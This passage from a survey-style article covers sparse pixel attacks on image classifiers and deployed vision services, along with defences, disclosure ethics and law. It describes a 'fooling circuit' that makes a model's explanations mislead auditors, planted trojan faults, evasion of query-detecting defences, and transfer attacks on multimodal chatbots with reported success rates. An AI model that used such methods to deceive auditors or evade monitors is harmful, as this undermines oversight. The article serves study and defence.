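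Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a related problem with feature visualisation. This technique adjusts random noise until it strongly activates one unit of a network, in the hope that the resulting picture shows what the unit detects. They reasoned that a good picture of a cat should activate much the same units as photographs of cats, so they compared how a network processes two photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and the artificial pictures. Ordinary networks processed the artificial pictures largely along different paths from the photographs.

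The result may not carry over to sparse attacks, which start from a photograph and leave nearly all of it unchanged, but the same check would work on them. If a bee photograph that an attack has turned into a "fly" activates the units that real flies activate, the attack probably exploits the features the model normally uses to recognise flies. If it activates different units, the attack has found a real fault, but one that has little to do with how the model recognises flies.

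That difference hardly matters for security, because a model that fails on an image with ten strange pixels has a weakness even if no camera would produce the image by itself. The difference does matter when someone uses the attack to explain the model's decisions about ordinary photographs.

### Models built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the owner of a model can make its explanations show almost anything. Their "fooling circuit" relies on a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from artificial pictures. Suppose the original network has one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. The circuit works as follows:

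- For a photograph, the classifier outputs 1. This blocks the doughnut signal, and a new unit passes on the feather signal.
- For an artificial picture, the classifier outputs 0. This blocks the feather signal, and the new unit passes on the doughnut signal.

The new unit therefore responds to normal images as the feather unit does, but feature visualisation produces a doughnut. The researchers added such circuits throughout the last layer of Inception-V1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The small loss came from errors by the classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time. With another method, they made feature visualisation produce nearly identical pictures for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 without changing the model's accuracy. As an example of who might do this, they describe a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from an auditor,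 although they think such cases may be rare.

A sparse attack is harder to fake in one respect, because the auditor runs the model on the altered image and sees whether the decision changes. But the owner could still mislead an auditor who draws conclusions about ordinary photographs. A circuit that recognised isolated extreme pixels could send images containing them to a different part of the network, where the auditor's attacks would find harmless-looking weaknesses. Geirhos and colleagues did not build such a circuit, but their detector suggests it would be possible, since isolated extreme pixels should also be easy to recognise.

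### Small sets that mean nothing to people

The objections so far concern altered images. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for small sets of unaltered pixels that are enough for a confident decision when the rest of the image is masked. Models trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of the image masked, although people could not make out any meaningful feature in the remaining 51 or so pixels. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the model's confidence rests on patterns that look like nonsense.

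These sets resemble abductive explanations but guarantee less, because the test fills in the other pixels in only one way. A mostly masked image is also unnatural, so the model's confidence may be just another reaction to strange input.

The ImageNet results make that reply less convincing. Border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. A network trained on border pixels can label new images correctly only if those pixels carry information about the classes. The patterns therefore seem to be a property of the data set, like the brittle features of Ilyas and colleagues.

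When a sparse attack returns a scatter of pixels that looks meaningless, it may have correctly found what the model uses. Measures that give higher scores for changes on the object, such as the one used for SAIF, would then score the wrong attack higher. But a correct list of pixels that nobody can interpret does little to help a person predict the model's next mistake. Carter and colleagues report that combining several models, or randomly hiding parts of the input, can reduce overinterpretation, so it may be easier to change a model that overinterprets than to explain it.

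### Predicting a mistake and then causing it

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They used an attack to form a hypothesis about a ResNet-50, then tried to fool the network with ordinary photographs that should work if the hypothesis was right. If a person can use an explanation to cause a new mistake on purpose, the explanation contains something true about the model.

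Their attack changes an image generator instead of individual pixels. The generator, BigGAN, turns lists of internal numbers into realistic pictures. The attack searches for a change δ to those numbers that minimises the average of

L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + L_reg

over many source images x, transformations t and locations l. Here, A produces the image with the generated patch inserted, C is the classifier, and L is small when C returns the target label y. L_reg discourages fine, noisy patterns. Because the patch has to work on different images and in different places, it can't depend on the details of any one photograph. It covers a sixteenth of the image, or 3,136 pixels at 224 × 224.

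Turning bees into flies took four steps:

1. The researchers generated patches that made the network label bee photographs "fly".
2. They looked for shapes that the patches had in common, and found coloured circles.
3. They chose a natural object with the same feature, a traffic light.
4. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into photographs of bees.

For one photograph, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". A traffic light has no obvious connection with flies, so few people would have guessed this without the attack.

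The hypothesis was specific to bees. When the researchers generated patches to turn traffic lights into flies, the patches had different features. The network had apparently learned that a bee together with coloured circles means "fly", but not that coloured circles mean "fly" in general. For another pair, Indian and African elephants, the researchers also tried a method based on feature visualisation, which ignores the source image. They found no sign that it could help identify useful objects to paste.

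Casper and colleagues also made a patch by optimising its pixels directly. It contained fine patterns but no recognisable object, so it didn't help them choose an object to paste. In a comparison of seven ways to make patches, optimising pixels directly was the least effective at producing the target label. The generator therefore seems to have made the attack stronger as well as easier to interpret.

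The evidence for the pasted photographs is promising but selective. The researchers tried each object on 50 photographs and showed the six in which confidence in the target label rose most. For most of the attacks, they tried up to ten objects. How much this selection matters depends on how often an unrelated object would work by chance. If a random object turned 5% of bees into flies, at least one of ten objects would have a 32% chance of fooling the network on six or more of the 50 photographs. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

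Another result suggests that chance successes are rare for most labels. When the researchers pasted small pictures of the target class into other images, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. But the network may mistake a bee for a fly unusually easily, and anything that hides part of the bee might cause that mistake. Pasting unrelated objects of the same size into the same 50 photographs would show whether it does. Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept and call for more rigorous ones.

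They also announced work on a benchmark with planted faults, known as trojans. Researchers train a model to make a particular mistake whenever a certain feature appears. People who don't know the feature then try to find it with an interpretability tool. Since the researchers know the feature, they can count how often each tool leads people to it, without judging whether an explanation looks plausible.

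### What a sparse pixel attack would need to pass

A planted fault would be a good first test for sparse attacks. Suppose researchers train a model to return "toaster" whenever five particular pixels are white. Fifty pixels chosen at random from a 224 × 224 image have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the five, so an attack that returned 50 pixels would be convincing even if it found only some of the five.

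An untargeted attack might still miss the fault. Attacks such as σ-zero can often fool an ordinary model by changing only a handful of channel values, so a model with the planted fault would probably have many other weaknesses just as small. A targeted attack has a better chance, because reaching a particular label usually takes more changes. When Lin and colleagues tested VGG-16, targeted attacks changed an average of 136 channel values, more than twice as many as untargeted attacks. If "toaster" took 15 values and most other labels took over 100, the researchers would have good reason to suspect a planted fault. They could then check whether the attack changed the same pixels in different images.

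Natural faults are harder because their location usually varies between images. A pixel on a bee's wing in one photograph can be background in another, so coordinates don't help predict errors on new images. The researchers would have to attack many photographs and describe the changed pixels by what they lie on. If the attack kept adding bright pixels to the wings, they could predict that the model would mistake bees with water droplets on their wings for flies.

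They would then need to test the prediction on new photographs, with real droplets instead of artificial pixels, and report the result for every photograph. They should also test droplets on other parts of the bee and different small marks on the wings. If droplets on the wings work no better than these alternatives, the attack has found pixels that change the decision but not what the model responds to in real photographs of bees.

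## Attacks on models in service, and their ethics

A model in service is one that a company runs for customers, who send it inputs and receive its answers. Laboratory studies of transfer usually give the attacker a target with a known image size, a known list of classes and fixed parameters, none of which commercial services offer.

### What changes outside the laboratory

A service may resize, crop or recompress an image before its model receives it, which can weaken sparse attacks in particular. For example, a service might halve an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. If an attacker turns one pixel in a black block white, the model then receives a pixel only a quarter of the way from black to white, whereas a dense attack that brightens all four pixels equally keeps its full effect.

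Another difficulty is that a service may return several reasonable labels for one image, so researchers have to decide which ones count as correct before they can say whether an attack worked. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent a handwritten zero to Amazon's image service, AWS Rekognition, which returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol" but not the digit. For a photograph of a baseball, it ranked "Sports" and "Sphere" above "Baseball".

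*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) describes Google Cloud Vision as much harder to attack than a standard ImageNet model, because it has more classes, the exact classes are unclear, and it returns only the most likely labels. The short list mainly hampers targeted attacks, because the attacker has no score to improve if the chosen label isn't on it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can watch the correct label's score fall until the label drops off the list.

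Suya and colleagues point out that some attackers can query a model as often as they like. Their example is an encrypted model that runs on the attacker's own computer, inside a secure part of the processor. The attacker can't read the model's parameters, but nobody monitors or limits the queries.

Companies also update their models. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports a large difference in its attack's efficiency against Google Cloud Vision between January and May 2019, and notes that the service was becoming more robust. A published success rate therefore describes the version tested, which may no longer exist.

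If a service runs an openly published model without modification, anyone can download the same model and attack it with full access. The attacker's task is then much easier than in the laboratory, because the surrogate and the target are identical. Only the service's preprocessing and monitoring could stop a white-box attack from working on the live system.

### A large test of four services

Mao and colleagues tested image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They attacked 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, producing 36,000 altered images. For each class and service, they made a list of acceptable labels from the service's output for the original photographs. An altered image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained above a confidence threshold. They also recorded how often a service returned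 the surrogate's wrong label.

The table shows averages over all the combinations that used ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassified | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates apply to an attacker who picks a method at random. They count every image sent, so they may include photographs that the service would have mislabelled without any attack.

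The last column is weak evidence that an attacker can choose which wrong label a service returns. Alibaba's service returned the surrogate's wrong label for 9.7% of images but misclassified only 6.4%. So for at least a third of the images where it returned that wrong label, it must also have returned an acceptable one.

Mao and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the services, and the ranking did differ between tasks. They also attacked gender classification on every service except Google's, which did not offer it. Alibaba's service had the lowest misclassification rate on objects, but it mistook women for men in 8.2% of the altered images, more often than Amazon's (2.8%) or Baidu's (6.9%).

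The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of surrogate. On object photographs, FGSM, which takes a single step along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, had a success rate about 12 percentage points higher than DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary. Using a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet lowered the success rate by about two points, and the surrogate's depth made no measurable difference. The laboratory finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks transfer better from simpler surrogates did not hold here, although they measured simplicity differently.

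The weak result for DeepFool suggests that the smallest sparse attacks would also do badly, since they too barely cross the surrogate's boundary. Mao and colleagues found that a perturbation's ℓ2 length predicted success much better than its largest single change. Perturbations with a large maximum change but a small length, like those of the smallest sparse attacks, could transfer poorly. On an ordinary ResNet-18, σ-zero needed a median of five changed channel values, which have an ℓ2 length of at most 2.2. A dense attack that moves every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by 16/255 has a length of 24.3. But none of the nine attacks in the study limited the number of changed pixels, so applying its results to sparse attacks is an extrapolation.

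### Higher success rates and easier definitions

Other studies report much higher success rates on Google Cloud Vision. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) makes a dense perturbation that fools a group of surrogates together, then uses the target's outputs to adjust each surrogate's weight. It therefore searches over one number per surrogate instead of one per channel value. The attack succeeded on 91% of 100 images that the service had first labelled correctly, with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

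*StyLess* (2023) transferred dense attacks from a single surrogate and reported an 85.2% success rate on 1,000 images, compared with 75.6% for an earlier method. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used only queries and succeeded on 70% of 50 images after 5,000 calls to the service.

These studies defined success differently. Cai and colleagues and *StyLess* required only a change in the top label, while *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tried to remove all three of the original top labels. Suppose a service labels a photograph "dog", "mammal" and "grass", in that order. An attack that only replaces "dog" with "cat" would succeed under the first definition but not the second.

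| Labels after the attack | Top label changed | No acceptable label left | Original top three gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal, dog, grass | yes | no | no |
| grass, plant, lawn | yes | yes | no |
| textile, pattern, art | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the service still recognises the dog, but the attack counts as a success under the easiest definition. Cai and colleagues' 91% and Mao and colleagues' 23.2% are therefore not directly comparable. Cai and colleagues' method is probably still much stronger than an average transfer attack, because its success rate was also close to 100% on laboratory models, where success was defined in the usual way. However, both results date from 2022 and are weak evidence of how vulnerable the service is now.

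### Sparse attacks on deployed services

No published study appears to have measured how often sparse perturbations made on a white-box surrogate fool a deployed service. The surrogate attacks described above were all dense, as was Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind. Song and Jung tested only public laboratory models.

*GreedyPixel* comes closest, with examples from Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition in which the attack changed fewer than 50 pixels. Because the surrogate only ranks the pixels, these examples belong to the weak form of the transfer argument. Individual examples show that the attack can work on a live service, but not how often it works or whether a random pixel order would have worked as well.

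### Closed models that take images and text

Recent work has moved from labelling services to chatbots that accept images. These chatbots answer in sentences rather than labels, so researchers need another way to define a successful attack. In a typical targeted attack, the attacker alters one picture until the chatbot describes it as if it showed a second, chosen picture. Researchers then use a language model to score how closely the descriptions of the two pictures match.

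*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of over 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A 2026 follow-up by the same group, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compares the first method with an improved one on three later models.

| Target | First method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
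| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |

Both methods are dense and use surrogates whose parameters are public. They show that transfer to closed commercial models can be very effective, even when the attacker chooses the outcome, but that success can depend heavily on the target. The improved method worked every time on one model and less than a third of the time on another. All of these models have newer successors, for which the rates may differ. The results don't show whether a handful of critical pixels would transfer.

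### Training against sparse changes

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. At each training step, an attack perturbs a batch of images and the model learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. The attack must be fast because it runs on every batch. Zhong and Liu used 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD per batch and allowed more changed pixels during training than in the final test. They then attacked the trained models with two versions of Sparse-PGD and with Sparse-RS, a random search attack, and counted an image as safe only if all three attacks failed on it.

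| Data and test budget | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Against PGD₀, better version | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Against Sparse-PGD, better version | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Against PGD₀ | 76.0% | 1.8% |
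| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Against Sparse-PGD | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| Traffic signs, 600 pixels | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, 600 pixels | Against Sparse-PGD | 99.8% | 85.4% |

ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. On all three data sets, training against Sparse-PGD made the model far more robust and reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly or not at all. Training against the weaker attack PGD₀ or against dense changes barely improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, four models trained against ℓ∞ attacks had robust accuracies between 5.3% and 6.7%.

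The tests also show why a defender shouldn't rely on gradient attacks alone. The best CIFAR-10 model was 81.7% accurate under the stronger version of Sparse-PGD, but 61.8% accurate under Sparse-RS. The gap came from gradient masking: training had made the gradients less useful for finding harmful pixels, but changing some of those pixels could still fool the model. If Zhong and Liu had used only their white-box attack, they would have overestimated the model's robustness by about 20 percentage points.

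Training against scattered pixel changes doesn't protect well against changes arranged in other ways. The ImageNet-100 model trained this way had a robust accuracy of 61.2% when the attacker could change any 200 pixels. Its accuracy fell to 10.0% when the attacker could change two patches of 10 × 10 pixels, also 200 in total. A model trained against such patches reached 35.8%. A sticker on a road sign resembles a patch more than scattered pixels, so developers would have to train against both.

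### Detecting repeated queries

A service can also look for attacks in its query history. A query attack sends many versions of one image, while most customers send images that differ substantially from one another. Sparse query attacks should be especially easy to spot. GreedyPixel, for instance, tries eight versions of one pixel before moving to the next, so consecutive queries are nearly identical.

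Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) built such a detector, *Blacklight*. It computes a compact fingerprint of every incoming image and rejects images whose fingerprints closely match earlier ones. In their tests, it detected all eight query attacks, often after a few queries, and blocked them from finishing. Since it compares images rather than accounts, an attacker can't evade it just by opening a new account.

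That result did not hold against attackers who adapted. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) modified existing attacks to account for the detector's behaviour. Success rates against *Blacklight* and similar defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets. A detector therefore makes attacks harder and stops standard tools, but it doesn't reliably protect against someone who studies it.

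Detectors of this kind also do little against transfer attacks, because a finished adversarial example needs no trial queries. Cai and colleagues' attack needed about three queries per image. A location prior helps an attacker avoid detection much less, since GreedyPixel still needed thousands of queries per image even when it used a surrogate's ranking.

Another approach is to make the answers less informative. *PuriDefense* (2024) proposes cleaning patches of each incoming image with randomly chosen models. Query attacks rely on small differences between answers, and the randomness adds noise to those differences. To show that the threat is real, the paper describes a successful attack on Google's service using an altered image that looked almost the same as the original. The demonstration used only one image, so it gives no success rate.

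### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object to much of this research in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. In one of their case studies, phishers got pages past a commercial detector with simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo, rather than optimised perturbations. A real system also has several parts, including fixed rules and human reviewers, so fooling its model may not be enough.

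Simple methods can work against image services. Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, evaded Microsoft's object detection on 52% of attempts and Google's on 36%, without the small, carefully computed noise of a standard attack. They also hid text in images so that people with limited time missed it in 90% of cases, while Google's text recognition could still read it. An attacker who can get these results with simple images has little reason to train a surrogate.

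Defenders can reasonably reply that attackers choose the easiest method that works, so gradient attacks become more attractive if a company blocks the simple tricks. These attacks don't require much expertise once someone has published the code, and one skilled person can make an adversarial example that many others reuse. Records of known attacks are also biased towards crude ones, because people may never notice a successful attack that looks like an ordinary photograph.

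The objection still matters for setting priorities. A company with a limited budget should first test the attacks that cost least and do the most damage. Suya and colleagues make a related proposal that researchers compare transfer attacks by their success within a given amount of time rather than after a given number of steps. White-box sparse attacks currently look like a low priority for an image service because they require a surrogate, isolated pixels may not survive resizing, and published tests give no success rate on any live service. They remain useful to a company for testing its own model, because the company has the white-box access that outsiders lack.

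### What ethics statements justify

The same attack method can help a defender find a weakness and an attacker exploit it. Papers usually acknowledge this in a short statement. Song and Jung write that they aim to understand vulnerabilities and help people develop more robust systems, and they plan to release their code. Cai and colleagues accept that others could use their attack maliciously, but hope that publishing it will reduce "technological surprise" and encourage more reliable models.

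These statements establish the researchers' intentions, but whether publishing an attack does more good than harm depends on what it adds to the methods attackers and defenders already have. Sparse-PGD clearly helps defenders, because training against it produced models that withstand most attacks that change 20 pixels. Song and Jung's method improves attacks on unseen models, but their experiments do not include a defence. It therefore helps defenders less directly, although better tests can reveal that a model is weaker than its owner thought.

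Publishing sparse attacks probably adds little harm at present, because dense attacks transfer much better in most comparisons and anyone can already download code for them. This argument is weaker when an attacker can change only a few elements, for example when adding features to a malicious app without breaking it. It is also weaker when researchers publish a finished example that works on a particular service, since using the example takes no skill.

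### Testing a live service without permission

Researchers can attack their own copy of a model without affecting anyone else. They can repeat the experiment, use gradients and publish everything needed to check the result. They can also easily imitate many features of a real service, such as resizing, a short list of labels or a limit on queries. But they can't learn from a private copy how a particular company processes images or how quickly it notices an attack.

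Testing the live service can answer those questions, but it uses a system that belongs to someone else. Sending altered photographs of pandas to a labelling service usually does little direct harm, because only the researchers' own answers change. The harm can be serious if the service learns from the images it receives, or if the test affects a content filter that protects other people. Sending 36,000 images once to each of four services also takes 144,000 queries, enough to burden a small provider even if the researchers pay for them.

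Ideally, researchers ask the provider for permission and agree on the limits of the test. Critics point out that a company could refuse in order to avoid bad publicity, and users would then know less about the system they depend on. A reasonable compromise for a test without permission is for researchers to use their own accounts and images, send few queries, and stop once the result is clear.

Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the company and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. This custom doesn't fit adversarial examples perfectly, because a company can often repair a software bug with a small change, whereas making a model more robust may require retraining it, and the new model may fail on other examples. A transferable attack may also affect many companies, including some the researchers don't know about. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre,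 Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a way to pass them on to every affected developer.

Even if a company can't fully fix a vulnerability, early disclosure gives it time to add monitoring or warn its customers. Researchers can also show the risk by publishing average success rates without releasing the working attack images, although this makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

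### When explanations help attackers

A published explanation may also help attackers, because it lists the input elements that can change a model's decision. Zhang and colleagues estimate a model's gradient by adding random noise to an image many times and combining the resulting changes in the model's output. They present this as a way to explain closed models and demonstrate it on OpenAI's GPT-Vision. But many black-box attacks also try to estimate the gradient, and the same paper uses its saliency maps to attack laboratory models.

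In the GreedyPixel experiments, pixel rankings from other models helped the attacker far less than the target's own ranking. Publishing the critical pixels of a research model therefore gives little help to someone attacking a different model, but it could help considerably if a company has that exact model in service.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. People can correct some faults, such as the grey edge pixels in computer-generated digits, only if someone explains them. Users may also need an explanation to challenge a decision. A company could give a person the reasons for a decision about them, provide detailed maps to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, and limit how many explanations each account can request. It should also assume that determined attackers will estimate some of this information from the model's answers.

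### Computer-misuse law and safe harbours

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) found that courts disagreed about the act's scope, so the same research could be lawful in one part of the country and risky in another. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the act narrowly, holding that a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose.

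This ruling reduces the risk for a researcher who sends altered images through an ordinary account, although it did not concern machine learning. The act also makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer, which could matter for an attack that disrupts a service. Since 2022, the Department of Justice's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

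The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access, and Parliament passed it without a specific defence for security research. In December 2025, the government said it was looking at adding one. Until one is in force, written permission from the provider is the safest basis for a test.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who test its system in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose system the test affects.

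### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides common terms for attacks and defences, including the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. Companies and regulators can use these terms to specify which attacks a test should cover. The taxonomy is guidance rather than law, so it does not permit anyone to test a service or require a company to withstand a particular attack.

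Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, including adversarial examples, which the article names. The article gives outside researchers no right to test these systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how people use it. A system that identifies people by their faces could be high-risk, but a general service that labels holiday photographs normally would not be.

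These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 15 does not set a minimum robust accuracy or a number of altered pixels that a system must withstand, so providers will have to look to technical standards to decide which sparse attacks to test.
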